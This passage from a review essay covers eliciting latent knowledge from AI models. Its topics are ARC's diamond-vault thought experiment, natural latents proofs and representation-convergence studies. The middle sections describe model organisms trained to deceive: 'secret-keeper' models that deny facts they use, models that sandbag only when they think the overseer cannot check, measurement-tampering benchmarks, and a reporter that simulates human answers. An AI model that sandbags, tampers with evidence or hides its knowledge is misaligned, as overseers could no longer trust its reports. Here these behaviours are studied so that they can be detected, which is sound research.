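Causal tests can also narrow the choice of translation. If a variable represents the diamond's position, changing it and rerunning the predictor should change the predicted video accordingly. *MechELK* (2026) proposes a score for how much an internal feature causally contributes to the knowledge a model expresses, to separate real knowledge from accidental correlation. A causal role shows that the network uses a feature, but doesn't by itself show which human word the feature matches.

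Several entrants for a prize from the Alignment Research Center (ARC) proposed compressing the predictor's state or intervening on it. ARC's counterexample to training on interventions is a bad reporter that monitors one part of the network as a signal. While the signal looks normal, the reporter answers by simulating a human. If somebody alters the signal, the reporter treats the alteration as a description of an imaginary situation and answers as a human would about that situation. The smallest change that flips an answer is then a change to the signal, and all the follow-up answers seem sensible. Such a reporter is contrived, and intervention tests should still catch many cruder mistranslations.

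Researchers could also follow each feature from the point in training when it first appears, much as the causal theory of reference traces a name back to its first use. This might work for a successor fine-tuned from the older model, but not for one trained from scratch, because its concepts didn't develop from the older model's.

### Whether a general solution would prove too much

Another objection applies to any method that guarantees a safe translation. Suppose a question has a true answer in every case under consideration, and people can label an easy set of those cases perfectly. Suppose also that the method never wrongly answers "Yes" and always correctly answers "Yes" in at least one case outside the easy set. The developers can then add that case to the easy set and run the method again. If they can always find a predictor that computes something useful for the next case, this process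 can stop only when it has answered every case correctly.

It would be surprising if a method could do this. If a robot surgeon turned a dog into its mirror image, down to the molecules, the dog would seem healthy but would starve because it couldn't digest any food on Earth. A mirror-image diamond would be as good as the original. The method would have to treat mirror-imaging as relevant to whether the dog is healthy but irrelevant to whether the diamond is in the vault. That seems to require some information about what people value in dogs and diamonds, although the labels covered only plain factual questions. According to this objection, a method with both guarantees probably can't exist, but the argument isn't a formal proof.

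The weakest step is the assumption that a useful predictor is always available. That assumption may already contain the information the method appears to create, since repeating a method can't extract more than its labels, predictors and built-in assumptions provide. The method could also keep improving forever without reaching every case. For example, a program that classifies essays might learn in each round to ignore one more blank space at the end, and never learn anything about a new topic. A realistic safety guarantee would also weaken with repetition. If each round has an independent 99% chance of adding no false label, the chance of having no false labels after 100 rounds is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%.

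The method could also answer "unclear" where the old concept no longer clearly applies. Christiano and colleagues ask only for answers to unambiguous questions, so the objection doesn't show that their goal is impossible. But it is still hard to say how a reporter would recognize an ambiguous question. An owner of the mirror-image dog who had never heard of molecular handedness might see nothing ambiguous about calling it "healthy".

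Christiano and colleagues suggest checking whether things look normal for the normal reason. They imagine overseers who think that miasma, or bad air, causes flu, and an AI that represents viruses instead. If ten guests fall ill after a party in the way the overseers attribute to miasma, the AI should say that miasma was present, because the overseers use the word for a pattern that has a real cause. It shouldn't say so if someone poisoned the guests. Christiano and colleagues admit that the boundaries are fuzzy here, and they wouldn't count a mistake about miasma as a convincing failure.

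ARC's later research builds on this question about normal reasons. In 2022 it proposed *mechanistic anomaly detection*. The goal is to explain why a network makes a prediction in trusted cases, and to raise an alarm when it makes the same prediction for a different reason. The overseers would learn that the diamond appears on camera for an unusual reason, without needing that reason translated. ARC has since concentrated on what would count as a good explanation of a network's behaviour. Anomaly detection could avoid the choice between the two reporters, but a successor with a new ontology might do everything for an unfamiliar reason, so every case would raise an alarm.

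### Experiments with hidden knowledge

Nobody can yet test these arguments on a model that understands far more than its overseers. Researchers instead build *model organisms*, models that they train to have a particular fault. *Attention Gathers, MLPs Compose* (2026) recounts an early example from 2023, in which Alex Mallen and colleagues finetuned "quirky" language models to make systematic errors when the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. Using probes on the activations of the middle layers, the researchers could often recover the right answer even when the model's output was wrong.

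This is encouraging evidence that training a model to give a false answer doesn't necessarily erase the true one. It is weaker evidence about translation, because the experimenters knew the correct answers and could express them in ordinary terms. The model had also learned the facts before it was trained to get them wrong, so the true answers had a good chance of surviving in a form that a simple probe could read.

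Measurement-tampering benchmarks from Redwood Research, also from 2023, are closer to the vault example. Each case has a real outcome and several measurements of it, and in some cases all the measurements indicate success even though the outcome didn't happen. A detector learns from cases the experimenters trust, then has to distinguish real successes from faked ones. A detector that relied only on the measurements would behave like the human simulator. Here too, the experimenters can score the detector only because they built the tampering themselves.

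Later work made the hidden knowledge less artificial. In 2025, researchers trained "secret-keeper" models that used a fact, such as the user's gender, while denying that they knew it. *Attention Gathers, MLPs Compose* describes how they compared methods that use only a model's outputs with methods that read its internals. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) avoids planting a secret by using Chinese language models that withhold politically sensitive facts. The researchers tried methods including writing the beginning of a model's answer for it, finetuning it for honesty, changing its activations and applying deception probes. But outsiders can check these facts in their own vocabulary, so the censorship doesn't create an ontology shift.

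*Split Personality Training* (2026) trains a second persona inside the model to reveal the model's knowledge, instead of training a separate network to interpret its activations. The persona's direct access to the model's internal states could make direct translation easier, but simulation could also become easier because the persona has access to everything the model has learned about how people think. If the persona's training examples contain only facts that the trainers know, both ways of answering could earn the same reward.

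Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) argue in *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* that a useful test model needs three properties. It should sandbag, or deliberately underperform, only when it thinks the overseer doesn't know the answer. It should resist attempts to elicit the answer, and it should keep the ability that gives it a knowledge advantage over the overseer. They trained a sequence of models by combining distillation from transcripts with counter-prompting and training against tampering. The strongest model resisted elicitation substantially better than earlier test models and kept the other two properties.

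If hidden knowledge was too easy to extract from earlier models, successes on those models probably overstate how well elicitation methods work. The condition for sandbagging, that the overseer appears ignorant, also matches ARC's problem better than the name "Bob" does. A model that misleads only under this condition needs some estimate of what the overseer knows, and it will look honest on every case the overseer can label.

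Finke and colleagues reproduce a gap in knowledge, but not the gap in concepts that an ontology shift also involves. To study the gap in concepts, experimenters could train a predictor on the individual squares of the Game of Life and a reporter on questions about moving objects. They would know both ontologies, but would label only the patterns that someone could identify from coarse counts of live squares. They could then score the reporter on patterns where the counts were misleading, to see whether it had learned to recognise the objects or only to give the answers someone would infer from the counts.

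## Conditions under which a translation must exist

Christiano and colleagues expected a map between the concepts of any two good models, but they could not explain why one should exist. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) proves that such a map must exist for one kind of concept. The guarantee covers a wide range of models whose concepts nobody has seen, so overseers could in principle rely on it before anyone has built the successor.

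Wentworth and Lorell describe two agents, Alice and Bob, who assign the same probabilities to some observations but explain them with different latent variables, which are quantities an agent infers but does not observe. They ask when Alice can be certain that her variable is a function of Bob's, so that anyone who knew the value of his could work out hers. In an honesty check, Alice is the overseer (a person or the older model) and Bob is the successor.

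### Mediation and redundancy

In one example, a sealed container of gas has settled to a steady temperature, and the observations X₁ and X₂ are the positions and velocities of the molecules in two chunks of the gas. The chunks are well apart, and each is large enough to hold a great many molecules. If one chunk is hot, the other probably is too, so each observation carries information about the other.

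The temperature, Λ, *mediates* between the two observations, which means that they are independent given its value:

P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ)

Someone who knows the temperature learns nothing about one chunk by examining the other, because the molecules' chaotic motion has scrambled every other detail. The temperature is also *redundant*, meaning that either observation alone determines it: Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂. Real chunks determine the temperature only approximately, and the redundancy error, H(Λ | Xᵢ), is the uncertainty in bits that remains after seeing one observation.

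Wentworth and Lorell call a variable with both properties a *natural latent*. Plenty of variables have only one. A complete list of the molecules in both chunks mediates, but neither chunk alone reveals it. The answer to "Is the gas above 20 °C?" is redundant, unless the temperature is very close to 20 °C. But it doesn't mediate, because two chunks that are both above 20 °C also share an exact temperature. Many pairs of observations have no natural latent. An exact one exists only if both observations reveal some common quantity and are independent given that quantity.

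### The two theorems

According to the first theorem, if one variable mediates between the observations and another is redundant across them, the mediating variable determines the redundant one. Suppose Bob's variable mediates between X₁ and X₂, Alice's is redundant across them, and some value of Bob's leaves two possible values for Alice's. Alice can read her variable from X₁ or from X₂, and the two readings always match. But X₁ and X₂ are independent given Bob's variable, so the two readings would vary independently and sometimes differ. This is a contradiction, so each value of Bob's variable leaves only one possible value for Alice's.

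A successor could therefore describe the gas with a thousand unfamiliar quantities and have no variable for temperature. If those quantities account for everything the two chunks have in common, they still determine the temperature.

The second theorem assumes that both agents' variables mediate and that the agents make the same predictions about X₁ and X₂. Under these assumptions, Alice's variable is guaranteed to be a function of Bob's, whichever variable he uses, if and only if hers is a natural latent. The "if" half follows from the first theorem. For the "only if" half, note that Bob may use X₁ itself as his variable. It mediates trivially, because someone who knows X₁ has nothing left to learn about it from X₂. Alice's variable must therefore be a function of X₁, and by the same argument it must be a function of X₂. A variable that is a function of each observation is redundant, and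 hers also mediates, so it is a natural latent.

Neither half of this argument requires Alice's variable to mediate. Overseers who only want answers in their own terms need a redundant concept and a successor whose variables mediate. For example, "Is the gas above 20 °C?" would be a safe question, even though its answer leaves out most of the information the two chunks share. If both agents use natural latents, each variable determines the other, so translation works in both directions.

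### A coin with an unknown bias

Wentworth and Lorell work through an approximate case with a coin whose bias (its chance of landing heads) is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Someone flips it 1,000 times and notes the median, which is in effect the side that came up more often, then does the same with another 1,000 flips. Suppose Alice's concept is the median of the first batch, and Bob thinks only about the bias.

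The bias mediates exactly, because the flips are independent given its value. The median is only approximately redundant, because the first batch determines it but the second leaves an average uncertainty of 0.058 bits about it. A rough calculation gives a similar figure. A thousand flips reveal the bias to within about 0.03, so the second batch leaves real doubt only if the bias is within 0.03 of one half. Such biases make up 0.06 of the range and leave about one bit of uncertainty, so the average over the whole range is about 0.06 bits.

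In the approximate version of the theorem, Alice's translation loss is at most the mediation error plus twice the redundancy error, which here is 0 + 2 × 0.058, or about 0.12 bits. The paper leaves a tighter bound of 0.058 bits as an exercise. This bound holds because, given the bias, the second batch gives no further information about the first batch's median. Bob's uncertainty about the median is therefore the same as if he also knew the second batch, so it can't exceed the uncertainty of someone who knew only the second batch. The actual loss, calculated directly, is about 0.04 bits, nearly all of it from coins that are close to fair.

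### When the successor predicts better

The theorems assume that Alice and Bob make the same predictions, but developers usually replace a model because the new one predicts better. Wentworth and Lorell reply that Alice and Bob need to agree only about the two chosen observations. *Condensation and Relevance* suggests that both might agree on the readings of scientific instruments.

Newtonian mass shows how this could work. Let X₁ be a slow-moving body's response to a push, and X₂ its weight on a scale. Either measurement reveals the body's mass, and the mass explains why the two measurements match. Any later theory that predicts the same readings and explains the match must therefore determine Newtonian mass, at least approximately. Wentworth and Lorell hope that scientists could use this test to check whether their work will carry over into theories nobody has thought of yet. Newton's predictions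 were wrong for bodies near the speed of light, so the guarantee doesn't apply to them. Field's finding that the reference of "mass" is indeterminate matters in those same cases.

*Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures*, an earlier post by the same pair, shows by counterexample that nearly equal predictions do not guarantee a translation. A channel carries a message of a million bits. Alice is almost certain that the output copies the input, and Bob is almost certain that the channel is broken and the output is unrelated noise. Each gives the other's view a probability of 2⁻⁵⁰, about one in a quadrillion, so their predictions are only about 50 bits apart by Kullback–Leibler divergence, the measure de Blanc used. Alice's natural latent is the whole message, while Bob's is empty because on his view the input and output share almost no information. Both latents are natural to within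 about a billionth of a bit, yet they differ by a million bits.

Several commenters doubted that this was a problem. One pointed out that a short paper reporting a decisive experiment can rightly change how scientists divide up a subject, so a small amount of evidence should sometimes change concepts a lot. Another thought that models trained on slightly different data would not differ in this way. The first reply defends the mathematics well, but overseers still have a problem, because a successor model could have read such a paper when its predecessor had not. The post also gives a partial fix. If the agents build their variables by a particular method, the contents still differ by about a million bits, but what the variables imply about the message differs by only about 100 bits on average. An addition to the post proves a general bound for this method, but the bound weakens as the number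 of observations grows.

### Concepts that leave only one trace

The redundancy condition is hard to meet for the concepts in an honesty check. In ARC's vault example, the overseers might take the camera's picture and the weight on the pedestal as their two observations. Normally, either is enough to tell whether the diamond is there. If a thief covers the lens with a photograph, only the weight still shows whether the diamond is there. Tampering with evidence often destroys the redundancy on which the guarantee depends.

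An average can hide this failure, as in the example of rare power cuts. Suppose the diamond is missing on only one day in a thousand, because a thief has taken it and faked the picture. The picture then has a redundancy error of only 0.011 bits, and the theorem limits the translation loss to 0.023 bits. But 0.011 bits is also the uncertainty of someone who has no evidence about the diamond on a given day, so a successor with no information about the thefts would still be well within the bound.

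Overseers may be able to find better observations. A single roll of a die reveals little about its bias, but if Alice and Bob split 1,000 rolls into two halves, each half reveals enough to make the bias nearly redundant across them. *Calculating Natural Latents via Resampling* points out that redundancy across two or three chunks is enough to match two agents' variables. For the diamond, the weight on the pedestal and the contents of the thief's bag would be enough. Nobody has to look in the bag, as long as both models make the same predictions about what is in it.

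The function model from the camera example is a successor that makes no such predictions, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. After an intruder cuts the power, there may be tool marks on the cable, and the intruder remembers doing it. "An intruder cut the power" is redundant across the marks and the memory, but the function model has no variable that explains why the two would match.

A more general theory, Sam Eisenstat's *condensation*, requires less redundancy. *A summary of Condensation and its relation to Natural Latents* illustrates it with 36 points on a plane, which form four clusters in two groups. Each latent variable has a label that lists the observations it contributes to, and only those observations have to reveal it. One point can give a fair estimate of its own cluster's centre without revealing anything about the centres in the other group. If two models both meet the theory's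 conditions perfectly, each concept in one, taken together with the broader concepts above it, is a function of the corresponding concepts in the other. A natural latent is the special case of a single variable that contributes to every observation. Condensation fits human concepts better than natural latents do, since a theft affects some parts of the world and not others. It still helps little with a fact that leaves only one trace.

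### From a guarantee to a usable translation

The proof of the second theorem also shows that the guarantee can mean little in practice, because Bob could use X₁ itself as his variable. A successor that did this might store the raw video of an unobstructed vault. The video determines whether the diamond was there, but anyone who wanted the answer would have to work it out from the pixels. The theorems are about information and do not limit the length of the translation or the work needed to find it. Wentworth and Lorell claim translatability only "in principle" and acknowledge that agents still have to work out which words refer to which natural latents.

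Wentworth and Lorell give two reasons to expect systems to represent natural latents. First, a natural latent contains the least information that any mediating variable can have, so a system that must predict some observations from others through a channel too narrow for the raw data should tend to compute it. Second, a natural latent is the most informative of the redundant variables, so a system that must cope with faulty inputs has a reason to track it. They call these intuitive expectations and don't prove them.

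The resampling method can construct such a variable. For the gas, it keeps one chunk fixed and randomly redraws the other from the probabilities implied by the first. The new version preserves only the temperature of the original. This works when the probability distribution is known, but nobody has that distribution for everything a large neural network predicts.

Such constructions add random noise to the variable, and for a year it was unclear whether a noisy natural latent implied a clean one. *Redux stochastic natural latent implies deterministic* (Lorell, 2026) reports a computer-checked proof that it does for any two observations. The proof was written with the help of language models after an earlier one failed. It shows that the clean variable's total error is at most 1,771 times the noisy one's. A noisy variable with an error of 0.001 bits therefore guarantees a clean one with an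 error of at most about 1.8 bits, a bound too loose to be useful for a yes-or-no question. Contributors have since reduced the factor to 96, and numerical tests suggest that the true value is around 2.

Tests on neural networks are at an early stage. Shallow Review's *Natural abstractions* estimates that the equivalent of one to ten people work full-time on the subject. A related experiment, *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery* (2026), searched a small network trained on a divisibility task for high-level variables, without a person proposing what they should be. The recovered variables matched one expected concept with an average correlation of 0.80, but matched other concepts less well. The researchers found the weaker matches hard to interpret because the network might have learned a different strategy, such as a shortcut that works only for numbers up to a million. They weren't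 testing for natural latents, but they faced the same problem as overseers, who must tell whether a search failed or the concept is missing.

### Whether human concepts are natural

Wentworth's *natural abstraction hypothesis* is broader than either theorem. *Abstractions are not Natural*, which objects that abstractions depend on the observer, summarises the hypothesis as the view that a wide variety of minds should converge on some compact, predictively useful summaries of the world. If everyday human concepts are among these summaries, a successor should have something close to each of them.

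In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, Wentworth traces most of his disagreement with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent pessimist about AI, to this hypothesis. Yudkowsky has written that an AI's thinking is "utterly alien on a staggering scale". Wentworth imagines an extreme version, in which a faithful translation of human concepts would be too long to fit inside the AI. People then could not give it instructions that reliably meant what they intended. In that case, Wentworth would consider a 99% chance of catastrophe reasonable. He puts the probability that Yudkowsky is basically right at about 10–20%.

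Yudkowsky's reply in the comments is more moderate than the line Wentworth quotes. He would not be surprised to find distinct thoughts about electrons in an AI. He expects more divergence in concepts about actions, and much more in reflective concepts, whose boundaries depend on the mind that uses them. An AI might have no notion of "easy to understand", because easiness isn't a property of the environment and the AI may have nothing like effort. Yudkowsky counts human values as heavily reflective. By the same reasoning, "Is the diamond in the vault?" should translate fairly well, but "How sure are you?" might not, and honesty checks depend on both kinds of question.

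One commenter answered that human minds are part of the environment, so a system that predicts people well benefits from having variables that describe what they value, even if it doesn't share those values. The first theorem supports this argument. If 500 readers give up on a book, another 500 probably will too, and any model that fully explains why the two groups match must contain enough information to determine how hard people find the book. But this would only show that the successor has the concept as it applies to people, not that it has an equivalent concept for its own thinking.

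A longer exchange concerned an AI that represents the whole world as quantum fields. Wentworth, arguing for a view he doesn't hold, claimed that such an AI could predict and influence people without using any human concept. His critic thought this made no practical difference, because the AI could always predict how a person would answer questions such as "Does this count as the company?" Another participant replied that this works only while there is a real person to predict. Once the AI acts where nobody is checking, "what a person would accept" has to come from whatever internal stand-in happened to match people's answers during training. An AI that answered this way would resemble ARC's human simulator, so the critic's reassurance is weakest where overseers most need an answer.

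David Jilk argued that an AI with no access to human concepts couldn't learn from human books, so it would have to rebuild science by slow experiment and would not be dangerous for a long time. If an AI can understand our science, he argued, it can probably understand our values too. Like Davidson's argument about untranslatable languages, this is convincing against a total failure of translation, but it doesn't rule out an AI that understands physics and misinterprets "tampered".

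*An Ontology of Representations* accepts the theorems but disputes their application to the world, starting with Wentworth's best example. To define the entropy of a gas, physicists must group its possible states into cells, and physics does not dictate the size of the cells. The essay concludes that supposedly natural variables depend on observers' choices. This objection seems weaker for temperature than for entropy, because chunks of gas of very different sizes all give the same temperature. Some choice remains, though, since the speed of a single molecule reveals little about the temperature. The theorems also assume that both agents divide up the observations in the same way.

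The essay also points out that temperature has no single physical basis, because a gas of molecules and a gas of photons can both have a temperature. The theorems don't need a common basis, since they apply to one container at a time. But people use the same word for both gases, and a translation that overseers worked out for molecules might not work for photons.

Its objection about data is harder to answer. Existing models learn from text, photographs and measurements that people chose to make with human instruments, so their agreement may reflect this shared human source rather than divisions that any mind would find. A reader who had trained several small networks replied that both sides were partly wrong. The reader reported that a network that could memorise its training text learned nothing that carried over to new material, but the same design grouped passages from unseen novels coherently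 when trained on more text than it could memorise. This informal result fits Wentworth and Lorell's expectation about systems with limited capacity, though the reader did not report measuring mediation or redundancy.

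## How far different neural networks converge on the same representations

Researchers can investigate part of the dispute about natural abstractions by giving the same inputs to separately trained networks and comparing their activations. Many such comparisons had already found similarities when *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposed that neural networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, even if their training data, tasks and kinds of input differ. The name comes from Plato's story of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of things outside. A photograph and its caption are like two shadows of one scene, and a network that learns enough from either kind of data should come to represent the scene. Quanta Magazine (2026) traces the work to early 2023, when larger networks trained on more data were plainly better at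 many tasks and nobody knew why.

If the hypothesis is true, it would help overseers. Huh and colleagues suggest that the next generation of bigger, better models will be even more alike, and that a simple function should translate between two similar representations.

### Measuring similarity

Neurons in separately trained networks have no known one-to-one match, so researchers compare which inputs each network represents similarly. A network turns each input into a vector, or list of numbers. Multiplying two inputs' vectors entry by entry and adding the products gives a measure of their similarity. A network's *kernel* is the table of these similarities for every pair of inputs. Given the same inputs, networks of very different sizes produce tables of the same size.

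The *mutual nearest-neighbour score* compares the k inputs most similar to a given input in each of two networks and measures the fraction that match. If a photograph's three nearest neighbours are a, b and c in one network and a, c and d in the other, two of the three match, so the photograph scores 2/3. The networks' score is the average over all inputs. Unrelated networks would average k/(n − 1) for n inputs, or about 0.01 for ten neighbours among 1,024 inputs.

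This score ignores how far away the neighbours are. *Centred kernel alignment* (CKA) compares the whole geometry. After subtracting each network's average vector from all its vectors, it computes

CKA = Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / √(Σ Kᵢⱼ² × Σ Lᵢⱼ²)

where Kᵢⱼ and Lᵢⱼ are the similarities of inputs i and j in the two networks. CKA is 1 if the kernels are identical apart from their scale. Suppose two tiny networks represent each of six photographs by a single number:

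| | Cat 1 | Cat 2 | Dog 1 | Dog 2 | Car 1 | Car 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | 0 | 1 | 10 | 11 | 20 | 21 |
| Network B | 10 | 11 | 0 | 1 | 20 | 21 |

Every photograph has the same nearest neighbour in both networks, so the mutual nearest-neighbour score for k = 1 is 1. But CKA is only 0.25, because network A puts the dogs between the cats and the cars, while network B puts the cats between the dogs and the cars. Anyone could still identify the cats without error from either network's number, so a low CKA doesn't mean a concept is missing.

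### What rose with capability

Huh and colleagues compared how 78 vision models represent photographs of places. They grouped the models by performance on a range of other visual tasks and found that models in the best-performing groups resembled one another most, while weak models varied much more.

Huh and colleagues then compared language models with vision models, using images from Wikipedia and their captions. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its arrangement of the captions resembled a vision model's arrangement of the images. Language models that were more similar to the vision model DINOv2 also did better on common-sense questions and mathematical problems. But the similarity reached only 0.16, or fewer than two shared neighbours out of ten. They left open whether the remaining gap was noise or a real difference.

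"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" offers three explanations for convergence. A network that has to do many tasks must satisfy more constraints, so fewer representations will work. A larger network can come closer to the best possible representation, if there is one, so large networks of different designs should end up with similar representations. Deep networks tend to fit data in simple ways, and this tendency may strengthen with size, which would steer large networks away from the many complicated solutions available to them.

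A mathematical argument supports the hypothesis in an idealised world where every event has exactly one image and one caption. Some networks learn by distinguishing things that occur close together from things that don't. With ideal training, the similarity such a network gives to a and b is, up to a constant,

log [P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b))]

The pointwise mutual information of a and b is log 4 if they occur together four times as often as they would by chance. The one-to-one match between images and captions preserves these probabilities, so an image network and a text network would learn the same kernel. Huh and colleagues ran a test with colours and found that co-occurrence in images and co-occurrence in text each gave roughly the arrangement that people perceive.

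Real captions leave out much of what an image shows, and Huh and colleagues suggest that the information captions and images share limits how similar the networks can become. Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, add that a table of co-occurrences would cover billions of items, while practical networks have vectors of a few thousand numbers at most. They know of no evidence that the table could be compressed that far. It is also unclear how the argument applies to language models, which learn differently.

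### What survives a correction for chance

Two networks can get a high CKA without having anything in common. For random activations, a rough calculation gives an expected CKA of r/(1 + r), where r is the length of the vectors divided by the number of inputs. With 1,024 inputs, this is 0.5 for vectors of 1,024 numbers and 0.8 for vectors of 4,096. Real activations are less random, but width still raises the score. Depth raises it too, because researchers often compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match.

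In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) corrected for both effects. They shuffled the captions among the images, searched all the layers again for the best match, and repeated this many times. They set the new zero at τ, the score that only about 5% of the shuffles exceeded. A raw score s becomes (s − τ)/(1 − τ), or 0 if s is below τ. For example, if τ is 0.4, a raw score of 0.5 becomes 0.17.

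Gröger and colleagues applied the correction to 204 pairs, each with one language model and one vision model. The correlation between CKA and the language model's capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for the nearest-neighbour score stayed near 0.85. They conclude that networks converge on which inputs are neighbours but not on the distances between them. They call this the *Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis* and present it as a refinement of the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, since networks that shared the same geometry would also share neighbours.

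*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) objects that this comparison changes two things at once. The nearest-neighbour score is local and ignores distances, while CKA is global and depends on them. The paper therefore uses a global measure that ignores distances, based on the *minimum spanning tree*. To build one, a program repeatedly adds the shortest link that joins two unconnected groups of inputs, until all the inputs are connected. The score is the fraction of links that two networks' trees share. In the example with six photographs, each tree has five links, and the trees share three of them (between the two cats, the two dogs and the two cars), so the score is 0.6.

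This score also rose with capability, and across 204 pairs its rank correlation with the nearest-neighbour score was 0.968. You et al. conclude that convergence extends beyond local neighbourhoods. But the two measures overlap by construction, because the tree includes every input's link to its nearest neighbour. These links make up more than half of the tree, as in the example, so the high correlation is weak evidence of global convergence.

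The result about distances is more convincing. In a test by You and colleagues, a shared link counted for less if the networks disagreed about its length. With one setting, where a 10% disagreement cuts a link's weight to 39%, average similarity fell to 39% of its original value for neighbours and 35% for trees. With a setting ten times stricter, it fell to about 6% for both. Reducing the weights was bound to lower similarity, but similarity also rose less steeply with capability as the requirement tightened.

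### Larger collections and newer models

*Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison with up to 15 million images and captions instead of 1,024. The similarity score based on each item's ten nearest neighbours fell from 0.135 to 0.008. In the small collection, a car's nearest neighbour may be the only other car. In a larger one, a vision model might find another car in the same pose, while a language model finds a caption about the same make of car. When the paper counted the nearest 1% of the collection as neighbours, the similarity stayed stable as the collection grew. Image and text networks therefore seem to share broad categories but not the finer arrangement within them.

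The rise in language models' similarity to vision models with capability has also slowed. Koepke and colleagues tested 55 language models and found that recent ones did not continue the trend on tests of reasoning and knowledge, although it partly continued on tests of common sense and text prediction. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026) finds that visually informative data is important for revealing the shared structure, and that caption length alone doesn't explain the trend. It suggests that similarity to vision models may be more closely related to semantic knowledge than to general capability.

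A language model's successor normally learns from text too, so comparisons between networks with the same kind of input are more relevant to ontology shift. They also provide better evidence of convergence. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) reports that similarity between such networks still grows with scale. In the large collections that Koepke and colleagues used, pairs of these networks, including two sizes of the language model OpenLLaMA, still scored between 0.35 and 0.62. These scores are far higher than those for image-text pairs, but they mean that at least a third of an input's nearest neighbours differ on average.

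### Shared attributes and rare words

To explain why inputs have similar neighbours but different distances across networks, Bangachev and colleagues suppose that a network represents an input as a weighted sum of directions, one for each of the input's attributes, plus some noise. A photograph of a lion might combine directions for "animal", "mane" and "grassland". The attributes belong to the input and are the same for every network, but each network has its own directions and weights. Under this assumption, inputs that share many attributes are neighbours in every good network, while their exact distances depend on the weights.

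To test this, they trained *sparse autoencoders*, small networks that rewrite a vector as a combination of a few features, here drawn from a list of 16,384. They compared 30 sets of representations from text, image and combined models. The sparse features usually matched better across networks than the original vectors did, especially when the networks took different kinds of input.

Their result about rare words matters most for overseers. They compared how language models and text-embedding models (networks that turn text into vectors, for example for search) arrange English words, in groups of 500 from the most common to the rarest. The networks were less similar on rarer words. The shortfall in similarity was roughly proportional to 1/√f, where f is a word's frequency, just as the error in an average shrinks with the square root of the sample size. Words a hundred times rarer would therefore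 have about ten times the shortfall. The pattern held when they compared only nouns, only verbs or only adjectives.

The largest model in these experiments had four billion parameters, and a frontier model learns from far more examples of any rare word. More data should reduce the noise, but representations of rare words would still converge less than those of common ones. "Tampered" and "access" are not rare words, but a network's training data will contain few descriptions of a photograph taped over a camera lens. If the same pattern holds for rare situations, two networks should differ most in the cases that overseers find hardest to check.

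### Networks that predict the effects of actions

The predictor in ARC's vault forecasts the results of a sequence of actions. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) studied small networks that do this in five simulated environments, including a maze and a task in which the network plans how to push an object. The networks had the same design, but each received its images through a different existing vision model.

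The predictors usually began less similar to each other than the vision models that supplied their images were, then became more similar during training. Learning to predict the same environment therefore seems to have produced some of the similarity. With longer training, the similarity sometimes kept rising and sometimes levelled off or fell.

One predictor, which used an older vision model design called ResNet, did not converge with the others. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to architecture. This predictor was also the worst planner in four of the five environments, so the difference might instead reflect weak capability. In the maze, however, it planned slightly better than three of the predictors that resembled the reference model, which supports the architectural explanation. A successor model with a new architecture might likewise differ from its predecessor more than its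 capability would suggest.

Similar neighbourhoods did not guarantee that networks could use each other's representations. Li and colleagues joined the first half of one predictor to the second half of another through a small trained connector. The best hybrid succeeded in 90% of its attempts in the maze, but another hybrid failed every time in an environment with a wall.

### Whether similar geometry means the same content

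Even if two networks had identical kernels, what their internal states mean would remain an open philosophical question. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026) applies an argument by the philosopher Jerry Fodor. Suppose an internal state becomes active when a dog appears, and also when a horse appears in poor light. If the state means "dog", its response to the horse is an error, but if it means "dog, or horse in poor light", there is no error. Correlation between the state and the world doesn't settle which meaning is right. A second network with the same responses would have the same ambiguity, so showing that the two networks are similar doesn't settle it either.

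Landau and Keren look for an answer in *teleosemantics*, a group of theories in which a state's content depends on its function. In animals, that function can come from evolution. The philosopher Nicholas Shea allows it to come from learning too, so his version could apply to neural networks. To apply it, researchers would have to find out how later parts of the network use the state and how the state contributes to success at a task, which comparing kernels can't show.

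Defenders of the hypothesis can reply that they need only a modest version of it. Landau and Keren accept that one can read it as the claim that networks converge on a shared statistical model of their observations, with no conclusion about what reality is like. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) defends an even weaker claim, that representations from different languages and kinds of input have a common structure. It treats as separate questions whether this shared structure is growing, whether it is becoming more accurate, and whether it reflects the fundamental level of reality.

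Overseers seem to need only a translation that gives correct answers, not a theory of content. But comparing the networks' kernels on footage of an undisturbed vault wouldn't show whether each network represented the diamond or only its picture. Adding footage of a taped photograph of the diamond would show whether both networks treat the photograph the same way. Even if they do, both might have mistaken it for a real diamond.

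### From similarity to translatable concepts

The argument from convergence to shared concepts is valid in its strongest form. If two networks' kernels matched exactly on every possible input, one network's vectors would be a rotation or reflection of the other's, and anything readable from one would be readable from the other. No real pair of networks comes close, and an imperfect average score doesn't limit how much of any particular concept could be lost in translation between them.

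Suppose researchers compare a predecessor and a successor on 10,000 pictures from the vault, ten of which show a photograph taped over the lens. The predecessor places those ten among pictures of thefts, while the successor places them among ordinary pictures of the diamond. If all the other pictures have the same neighbours in both networks, the nearest-neighbour score is 0.999. The score would be the same if the two placements were reversed, so the overseers can't use it to determine whether the successor has gained or lost the distinction they care about.

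CKA has a similar weakness because it gives most weight to the largest differences between inputs. In one of Koepke and colleagues' comparisons of images with captions, just three directions carried 80% of the weight. A distinction that changes the activations only slightly would hardly affect a CKA score. Similarity on one dataset may not carry over to another. According to *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025), it carries over better for vision models that learn without labels than for those trained to classify images or match them with text.

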